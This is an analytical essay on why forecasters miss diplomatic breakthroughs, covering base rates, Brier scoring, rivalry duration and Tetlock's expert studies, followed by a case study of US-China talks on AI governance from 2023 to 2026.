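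Scholars sometimes defend themselves by saying that their job is to explain, not to forecast. In *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch (2022) rejects this defense for anyone who gives advice, since a recommendation implies a prediction about what will happen if a government follows it. The experts who told Washington in the mid-1980s to stand firm and those who told it to offer concessions were both making predictions about Moscow.

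### Why "no change" usually wins

The end of a rivalry, like the fall of a fragile government, can be unlikely in any one year but likely over a longer period. If the yearly chance stays at 5 per cent, a yearly forecast of "no change" is right 95 per cent of the time, but the rivalry is slightly more likely than not to end within 14 years.

If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use this formula to show that a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war would mean a 63 per cent chance over a century. They also report that some people instead add the yearly chances together, which gives too high an answer, while others average them, which gives one that is far too low.

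| Years ahead | Chance that the rivalry has ended | Answer from adding | Answer from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 70% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 150% | 5% |

An analyst who has seen a hostile relationship survive for many years can easily extrapolate from that record and judge the rivalry as likely to last through the next decade as it was to last through the past year.

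Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it occurs and 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

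Take 100 rivalries with a 5 per cent chance each of ending this year, and suppose that exactly five do end.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never expects change | 0% for all 100 | 0.050 |
| Knows only the base rate | 5% for all 100 | 0.0475 |
| Can tell the rivalries apart | 40% for ten rivalries, of which four end; 1% for the other 90, of which one ends | 0.034 |
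| Can tell them apart but exaggerates | 100% for the same ten, 0% for the rest | 0.070 |

The forecaster who never expects change does almost as well as the one who knows the base rate, so people lose little under this scoring by ruling breakthroughs out. The third forecaster has skill, but six of the ten rivalries given a 40 per cent chance of a breakthrough carry on, and colleagues may well remember those six. The last forecaster has the same knowledge as the third but scores worse than the one who knew nothing.

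Other scores penalise a forecast of zero more heavily. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens. The forecasters studied by Tetlock and colleagues could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65 per cent of their answers were zeros. To compute logarithmic scores, the researchers had to replace each zero with 1 per cent.

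Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, described the same difficulty with two parrots, as Azar Gat recounts in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace. After thousands of days the blue parrot has always been right, and Zeira asked which one anybody would believe. If war breaks out on one day in 2,000, the blue parrot's Brier score is 0.0005, close to the perfect score of 0, because the score gives the day of the attack the same weight as every other day.

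### How long rivalries last

The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and real rates depend on which rivalries one counts. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identified 1,166 rivalries between pairs of states since 1816. They classed 63 of these, or about one in eighteen, as enduring, which usually means at least six military disputes between the same two states over at least twenty years. The enduring rivalries include those between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. Most of the others ended sooner, though some of the newest may still become enduring. Researchers who use other definitions have counted between 34 and 290 rivalries.

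The estimated chance that a rivalry will end therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's reference class. Two states that have clashed once or twice rarely go on clashing for decades, and a forecaster who considers only famous enemies is looking at the few that did. If those rivalries last forty years on average, the average chance of one ending in any given year is about 2.5 per cent.

Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, tested several explanations of why rivalries end on 63 enduring rivalries. Among the most likely causes were domestic politics and salience, meaning how much the two states cared about the issue in dispute. The evidence for sudden political shocks and for shared security concerns depended on how he measured them. He also found that the longer a rivalry has lasted, the more likely it is to end in the following year.

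If that is right, a rivalry becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, and observers are wrong to treat a long one as permanent. If the yearly chance of ending started at 2 per cent and rose by half a point each year, it would reach 12 per cent after twenty years, when most observers have stopped asking whether the rivalry will end. But the finding may be flawed. A rivalry has to last about twenty years to be listed as enduring, so none on the list can have ended before that. Unless the researcher counts only the years after a rivalry qualifies, the chance of an early end will look low and the later rate will seem to rise, whether or not it really does.

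Later researchers, using a different list of rivalries and a different statistical model, found that moves towards democracy and shared membership of international organisations that settle disputes both shorten rivalries. None of this work predicts when a particular rivalry will end, but an analyst could use it to put the yearly chance at 3 or 8 per cent instead of zero. That is modest, but more than most estimates offered during the Cold War.

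### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the long-range study, became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he watched political advisers explain away their mistakes about Gorbachev. In *Ignore confident forecasters*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock, Brand (2007) writes that liberals had been sure Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Each group had its own reason not to expect Reagan and a Soviet leader to end the Cold War together. After events proved them wrong, both groups, by Tetlock's account, found ways to claim they had been right.

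Tetlock made experts commit to their forecasts in advance for a study he published in 2005 after almost twenty years. Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The 284 experts gave more than 80,000 ratings. About 15 per cent of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

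The study found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that both had trouble beating a simple rule, similar to the blue parrot, that extended past rates of change into the future. Journalists often sum this up by saying that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading.

The long-range study used forecasts that Tetlock had collected from a few of these experts, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years and, in 1997 only, the chance that various borders would change over the same periods. The last forecasts could not be checked until 2022.

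| | New nuclear powers | Changed borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average forecast compared with the real rate | Too high | Too low |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat the other forecasters, while specialists on borders had no advantage. Most of the nuclear and border changes were bad news. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested bombs, and most of the border changes followed wars, in the Caucasus, the Horn of Africa, Ukraine and the former Yugoslavia. So forecasters overestimated one kind of bad news, nuclear proliferation, and underestimated another, border changes. The underestimate was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts, and the samples are too small for any of these results to be strong evidence.

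The questionnaire also included a question about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but none about which would give them up, so forecasters who expected disarmament in 1988 had no place to record that prediction. South Africa had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them by 1991, which it revealed in 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996. More countries gave up nuclear weapons in those few years than openly acquired them between 1988 and 2022.

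### Predicting rises and falls in violence

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2020 contest run by ViEWS, a research project in Sweden and Norway that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. ViEWS invited outside teams to predict how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change from October 2020 to March 2021, some for whole countries and others for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. The entries were computer models, so the contest tested what can be learned from data rather than how human analysts think.

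The organisers' score added a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong. On that score, a forecast of "no change" everywhere beat all nine country-level models. An independent committee thought it was a mistake to reward models for staying close to "no change", and judged the entries by their squared errors instead. On that measure, some of the models for countries and some of those for squares beat "no change".

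The models predicted rises in violence better than falls, for both countries and squares. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* suggests this is because conflicts tend to recur in the same places and spread to neighbouring ones, so models that rely on past violence do well. Such models also tend to predict more violence wherever there has recently been a lot. In October 2020, when the two sides in Libya's civil war signed a ceasefire, nearly every country-level model predicted more deaths there than occurred. Most of the models also missed a rise in violence, when fighting crossed from Mozambique into Tanzania.

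This is the best available evidence that good news is harder to forecast, but it is thin. Six months is a short period, and events in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique drove much of the result. A fall in deaths may reflect a lull, a victory by one side or the rainy season, and only sometimes a step towards peace. In a second contest a few years later, teams forecast the number of deaths instead of the change in it, and could submit a range of probabilities. This made it a better test of how honestly teams stated their uncertainty, but a less direct test of whether falls are harder to forecast than rises.

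### Betting on ceasefires

Since 2022, thousands of people have put probabilities on ceasefires through forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and betting sites such as Polymarket. It is hard to learn much from the results, as Ukraine shows. There was no general ceasefire there between March 2022 and December 2025, so someone who put the chance of one at 3 per cent in each of those 46 months would have had an almost perfect score without knowing anything about Russia. When the American government opened talks with Moscow in February 2025, traders on Polymarket put the chance of a ceasefire that year well above one half, but none came.

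Other wars stopped quickly. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May 2025 after four days of strikes, and Israel and Iran stopped fighting on 24 June after twelve days. Reports that Israel and Hamas were close to a deal proved wrong for months before a ceasefire took effect in January 2025. It collapsed in March, and they reached another in October. Someone who applied the low monthly rate from Ukraine to any of these wars would have missed the ceasefire.

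A forecasting platform may have dozens of questions about ceasefires in Ukraine, each with its own deadline, but they all depend on the same few decisions in Moscow, Kyiv and Washington. Statistically, they are closer to one observation than to dozens, so these records can't yet show whether forecasters are too pessimistic about ceasefires in general.

### Surprise attacks

Analysts also have a poor record on surprise attacks, the most serious kind of bad surprise, which suggests that good surprises are not unusually hard to see. Gat counts 13 wars in the twentieth century that opened with an attempt at a surprise attack, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and the attacker achieved surprise in all 13.

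People raised two objections when Gat told them this. There may have been failed attempts that nobody has heard of, and an attacker who sees that the other side is ready can wait. Gat answers that historians know the wars of the century very well, and that a perfect record is astonishing even if attackers pick their moment. His first answer is convincing. The second is weaker, because an attack put off for good never becomes a war and never gets on the list. Thirteen attacks is also a small sample. If defenders had a one-in-five chance of seeing each attack in time, there would still be about a 1-in-18 chance that all 13 succeeded.

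The defenders had often seen the troops but misjudged why they were there. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait, American satellites showed the build-up clearly, but Washington thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to win an oil field. Stalin thought the German army was on his border in 1941 partly to put pressure on him and partly because Germany feared an attack. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence thought Syria was massing troops on the Golan Heights because it feared Israel, whose air force had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September. It thought the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal was an exercise.

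In 1973, Israeli military intelligence interpreted preparations for an attack as signs of nervousness. After that failure, the worst in its history, it became quicker to suspect an attack. That change would have helped in 1973, but on the eve of Sadat's visit in 1977, the agency mistook Egyptian nervousness for a possible attack.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that this kind of correction can never remove the problem. A warning system that reacts to weaker signs will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and after enough of them people stop listening. Gat adds, drawing on Betts and others, that war is so rare compared with peace that no country can stay on full alert. Breakthroughs are rare too, but testing a weak sign of peace with talks costs far less than mobilising an army.

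Analysts sometimes foresee attacks. In February 2022 American intelligence announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine and gave a date that was wrong by two days. Gat suspects the Americans had a source high in the Russian leadership. The Ukrainian government did not believe the warning, and neither did any Israeli expert Gat heard, apart from one former minister. Israel also had some warning in 1973. Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat's, told the Israelis that war was coming the night before it began. In the preceding days the army had raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177 in case its intelligence service was wrong, and Gat thinks those tanks saved the Golan.

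His total also leaves out wars that began without any attempt at surprise. In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked Iraq after giving it a public deadline. A fair miss rate for bad news would include such wars, just as a fair rate for good news would include treaties that everyone had expected for months.

### Hopes that came to little

Lists of missed good news do not include the mistakes a forecaster would have made by expecting a breakthrough at every promising moment. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers each side had. In June 1979 President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a second agreement on long-range weapons. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never approved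 the treaty.

Whether détente was a false hope depends on what people expected of it. Those who thought in 1972 that the Cold War was ending were wrong by more than fifteen years. Those who expected only that the two hostile states would keep specific agreements did much better, since the treaty on missile defences lasted until 2002.

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people, and they stayed hostile for the next eighteen years. In June 2018 Ethiopia's new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, announced that he would accept the border ruling his predecessors had refused to carry out. He flew to the Eritrean capital in July, and the two leaders declared the war over. Few outsiders had expected the peace. Abiy won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2019, but by then the border crossings that had opened in September 2018 had closed again.

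In November 2020 Abiy's government went to war with the rulers of Tigray, the Ethiopian region next to Eritrea, and Eritrean troops fought on his side. The fighting killed more than 1,300 people in a single month, according to the data that ViEWS used, and produced one of the largest errors in that month's forecasts. Tigray's rulers had led Ethiopia during the border war and were Eritrea's bitterest enemies, and the reconciliation of 2018 seems to have been partly an alliance against them. By 2025 Ethiopia was accusing Eritrea of preparing for war again. But the two states have not fought each other since 2018, so a forecast that predicted only an end to their war would have been right.

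The American summits with North Korea achieved less. In 2017 the two governments were threatening each other with war. On 12 June 2018 Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore and signed a short statement committing North Korea to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, a phrase neither side defined. Their second meeting, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement because Kim wanted relief from most of the sanctions in return for closing one nuclear complex. North Korea tested no long-range missiles for about four years after November 2017, but then started again, and it did not give up any warheads.

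In all three cases, a dramatic meeting or signature was good evidence that tension would fall for a while but poor evidence that the underlying quarrel was over. Forecasts of the visit, the truce and the particular treaty would have been fairly accurate, while forecasts of lasting friendship would have done badly. This suggests that forecasters could treat a temporary fall in tension and the end of a quarrel as separate questions.

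### What lists of famous misses leave out

The table of eight breakthroughs at the start includes only events that surprised people, so it can't show how often breakthroughs surprise people. If forecasters saw 60 of 100 breakthroughs coming and only 40 of 100 attacks, an author could still pick eight famous examples of each that everyone had missed, and the two lists would look the same. Neither would include treaties signed on schedule or crises that passed, because there is little to write about them.

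Failures to foresee attacks are also better documented, because governments investigate them. Israel set up the Agranat Commission after the 1973 war, and the United States held a long series of inquiries into Pearl Harbor and a national commission on the September 2001 attacks. Missed breakthroughs rarely lead to an official inquiry, so researchers know less about what analysts were thinking beforehand, although the CIA's record on Gorbachev is an exception. Analysts may therefore miss good surprises more often than anyone has noticed. But they may instead miss them less often than it seems, because participants remember having been sceptical and the documents that would correct their memories stay closed.

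Hindsight also distorts the picture. People who know how things turned out tend to think they expected it, as the Israeli students' memories of their forecasts of Nixon's trips showed. They also judge forecasters by the one history that happened. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much this mattered by asking how forecasters' scores would have changed if events had gone a little differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, which they thought quite possible, the specialists' lead over the other forecasters would have grown, while a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

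A fair comparison would start with a fixed list of rivalries. Each year the same forecasters would estimate the chance that relations would become markedly better and the chance that they would become markedly worse, using thresholds of equal size, and researchers would score both estimates. Singer recalled that he and his colleagues had talked for years about studying how armed rivalries had wound down since 1815, but that none of them seriously did it. Tetlock's three-outcome questions came close to this design, but his published results mainly compare kinds of forecaster and do not separate welcome events from unwelcome ones.

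Suppose such a study followed 60 rivalries for ten years, and each year 3 per cent became markedly better and 3 per cent markedly worse. That would give 18 events of each kind. If forecasters missed 80 per cent of the improvements and 60 per cent of the deteriorations, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. To be reasonably sure the difference was real, the researchers would want about 100 events of each kind, which would take about 55 years at that rate.

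Researchers could get an answer sooner by checking decades of declassified estimates against what happened. The results would be of limited value, though, because agencies choose which estimates to release, and because a forecast that says only that something "may" happen lacks the numerical probability needed to calculate a Brier score.

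## US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The US-China talks on AI are too recent for declassified forecasts like the CIA's on Gorbachev, and neither government has published what its analysts expected. The scholars, journalists and former officials who have published forecasts generally expected little, and so far the two governments have agreed on little that binds either of them.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

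In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), this led to official talks in Geneva six months later. Unofficial dialogues had begun earlier. In a transcript from Brookings (2025), the head of the American side of one such dialogue counts eleven rounds in a little over five years. Its participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms together.

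US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments, and the Chinese from the foreign ministry, four other government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Expectations were low, and SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* described the meeting beforehand as an opening exchange of views. It ended without decisions or a joint statement. A month later, with the outcome already known, China-US Focus (2024) wrote that this was "as expected".

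Washington called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing described them in similar terms in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). But one contributor to the newsletter Geopolitechs called them a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", and another observed that neither government had a clear process for coordinating AI policy among its own agencies. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, the Chinese scholars Sun and Zhang (2024) urged the governments to meet regularly, but the governments did not hold another formal meeting on AI risk for two years.

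On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. If that is right, commentators who dismissed the talks that May and June did so too early.

The Lima statement was a small result, though. The United States had already made the same promise in 2022, so only China's agreement was new, and neither side offered a way to check that the other was keeping the promise. Neither leader had much reason to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so they gave up little by promising not to. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept. The Lima statement drew one such line, but it still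 allows many uses of AI, such as early warning, as long as a person makes the final decision.

### The trade war and truce of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments spent the year fighting over trade. Tariffs on both sides reached triple digits for a time, according to Commersant's *China to buy $17 bil in US farm products per year*. China restricted its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many high-tech products. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce.

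An unofficial group of American and Chinese experts met that same week. In their consensus document, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), the two delegations agreed on the "logic of de-escalation through negotiation". They also thought that AI posed systemic risks no country could handle alone, which left room for cooperation. They were right about the truce, but official negotiations were already under way when they wrote this.

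The American account of the truce was too optimistic. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but China had only suspended them for a year. Eleven months later, the White House was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". The American summaries of the 2026 summits may also be too optimistic.

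### Beijing, May 2026

Some observers saw an opportunity before the 2026 summits began. In April the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of disaster from advanced AI, collected encouraging statements by Chinese figures in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One of these figures was Yi Zeng, an AI scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Zeng's signature is weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do, but it shows that people in China could express such worries publicly.

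Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, listed upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* pointed out at the time that the White House had confirmed the dialogue only informally.

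Most American specialists were unimpressed. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "unexciting and almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote there that the main purpose had been to reaffirm the Busan truce, and that this did not appear to have happened. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggested that Beijing was buying time and correctly predicted that Trump and Xi would plan four meetings that year.

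The Heritage Foundation, which in 1986 had seen little prospect of agreement on medium-range missiles, was cautious again in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). It concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) were more hopeful and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

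The most useful comment on DigiChina came from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who explained why Beijing's interests might have changed. Anthropic, an American AI company, had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American firms would have tools for breaking into Chinese telecommunications and logistics networks while China had no comparable defences. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She added that Beijing also saw AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead, and would probably both promote and regulate them.

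Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators concluded that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared falling behind. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Seventy years earlier, John Foster Dulles had likewise interpreted Soviet troop cuts as a sign of weakness. The commentators also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and in November it did.

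### Washington, September 2026

On 19 September, four months after the Beijing summit, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were not reaching it. That weekend Bessent held trade talks with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and called them "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that this round included the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

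Foreign-policy and technology officials led the Geneva talks. In 2026, AI was one item in negotiations run by the Treasury and its Chinese counterparts. An observer who followed only the diplomats would have been watching the wrong officials, as in 1971 and 2023. The arrangement also makes the AI talks depend on the truce, since they could lose their venue if the trade talks broke down.

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results, with AI seventh of eight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

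| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

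The two texts are similar enough to show that officials negotiated the wording together. They differ mainly in the name used for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House stated that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text, published the same day, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the White House can report an agreement that the Chinese text does not reflect.

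The military item comes after the numbered list in the Chinese text. In September, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but they had not yet signed one. The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months, to January 2027.

The Associated Press saw "no major breakthroughs" in its report, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but added that some experts still considered the steps important. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would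 be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to report.

Meanwhile, Trump said publicly that he did not want new rules. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as intending to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Even before the summit ended, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the gap between Trump's statements and his officials' work. On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

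### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives a longer version, in which he hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

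Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not defined it specifically. Specialists use the word for AI that would surpass humans at almost everything, but Trump's administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. It is therefore hard to know which the leaders were discussing.

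The report of "minimum guardrails" warrants some caution because it comes from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator whose account of the trade talks is rosier than that of Reuters. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the truce that expires in January. According to the Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the fate of the truce would depend on a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December.

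The clearest claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who spoke to the television channel CNBC on 20 November. In one interview he described the leaders' understanding on military AI in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

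These are very different commitments. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then picked hundreds of targets that nobody reviewed, that would satisfy the third version, because a human launched the operation, but it would break the first. Even the narrowest version goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, both governments published the 2024 commitment in their official accounts, whereas the reports of the Shenzhen understanding rely on Bessent's interview. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

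It is not clear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. It was still due on 17 November, and by early December there seems to have been no public announcement of a separate session. Officials may nonetheless have met, since China's commerce ministry confirmed the September session only several days after it happened. Bessent had also said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. If they do, the technical comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected may not have happened yet.

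### Chip controls and Trump's stand on regulation

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The best chip China may buy under licence is still the H200, which Bessent described as Nvidia's second tier. Few Chinese orders have come in. Lee said in May that Beijing had been holding up purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology. Chinese AI companies want the chips, but both governments are now restricting the trade.

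Experts disagree about how chip controls affect the chances of an agreement. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Triolo objects to an Anthropic policy memo calling for tighter controls. He thinks publicly describing Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes makes technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. If Mallaby is right, tightening them before a summit could even strengthen Washington's position by giving it more to trade.

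The timing may also have been unplanned, because the Commerce Department writes the chip rules and the Treasury runs the talks with China. Bessent had publicly voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chips, although he played them down on 20 November. In 1988 and 1989, the Soviet General Staff limited the effect of cuts that Gorbachev had promised. Foreign observers can easily mistake the results of such disagreements for a plan.

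Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's position still leaves room for a narrow agreement with China, because a president who refuses to regulate American companies can still want a warning if a Chinese model gets out of control. But it makes a stronger agreement unlikely for now, because any limit on how companies train or release models would have to apply to American companies too.

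### An early breakthrough or summit language?

The hopeful reading is that talk of a race has hidden the start of real cooperation. After two years without a formal discussion of AI risk, the two governments agreed on a dialogue in May, held a first session and announced an incident channel in September, and reportedly agreed on guardrails in November. Beijing's fear of American cyber tools also gives it a new motive to cooperate. Trump may be more flexible in private than his public refusals suggest, as Kennedy was on inspections in 1963.

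Beijing's behaviour in November is better evidence of its interest in AI talks than any of the announcements. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. But in November 2026 Xi received Trump and discussed AI with him three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. As in the arms control cases, no longer making talks depend on other disputes can be a sign of real interest. But Xi was also hosting the leaders of some twenty economies that week, and cancelling the meeting would have put the truce at risk. He might have gone ahead even if he cared little about AI.

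The sceptical reading is that leaders routinely say such things at summits. The 2024 Geneva talks also came after a leaders' meeting and produced warm language, and were followed by a two-year gap. Agreeing to an unstaffed channel and an exchange of views requires almost nothing of a government, so one that only wanted to buy time would have agreed as readily as one that wanted limits on AI. By Bayes' rule, the agreement should do very little to change an observer's estimate of whether a government wants limits. The lack of binding text also supports the sceptical reading, but only weakly, since Kissinger and Zhou kept their most important understandings out of public view in 1971.

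The published evidence better supports the sceptical reading for AI, but the wider relationship has clearly improved. The two countries went from triple-digit tariffs to three summits and an extended truce, which would count as détente even if the AI talks came to nothing. This difference also makes the commentators' record hard to score. The experts who described the May summit as a small step were right about its size. But most published expectations gave no dates or probabilities, and nobody who expected "little" said whether an incident channel would count as more than that.

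Analysts usually give the competitive measures too much weight. One would expect chip controls and a race for better models whether or not the talks were leading to de-escalation. The US-Soviet arms race continued during the talks that led to the test ban and the INF Treaty.

### Facts that would tell them apart

The details of the incident channel would show more than another friendly statement from Miami, which would show very little because one is expected under both readings. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum on their hotline on 20 June 1963, five weeks before they initialled the test ban. The memorandum's annex specified the circuits and the equipment at each end. If Washington and Beijing name the offices that will run the AI channel, define a serious incident and exchange test messages, they will have done dull work that a government bothers with only if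 it expects to use the channel.

An AI alert from either side would be stronger evidence of de-escalation than all the summit statements so far, because the sender would be admitting that one of its own models had done something dangerous and might be revealing what the model can do. Such an alert might stay secret for years, however. Moscow first used its hotline to Washington in a crisis in June 1967, on the first day of the Six-Day War. China and the United States have had military telephone lines for years, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

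The military promises are easier to check, because the two armed forces either sign the crisis memorandum or do not. If they have not signed by the middle of 2027, the promise to do so "as soon as possible" will begin to look empty. If an official Chinese text repeated Bessent's point about human involvement, that would show that both governments mean the same thing, especially if the text specified which decisions the rule covers. Verifying compliance is harder, and neither government has publicly proposed a way to do it.

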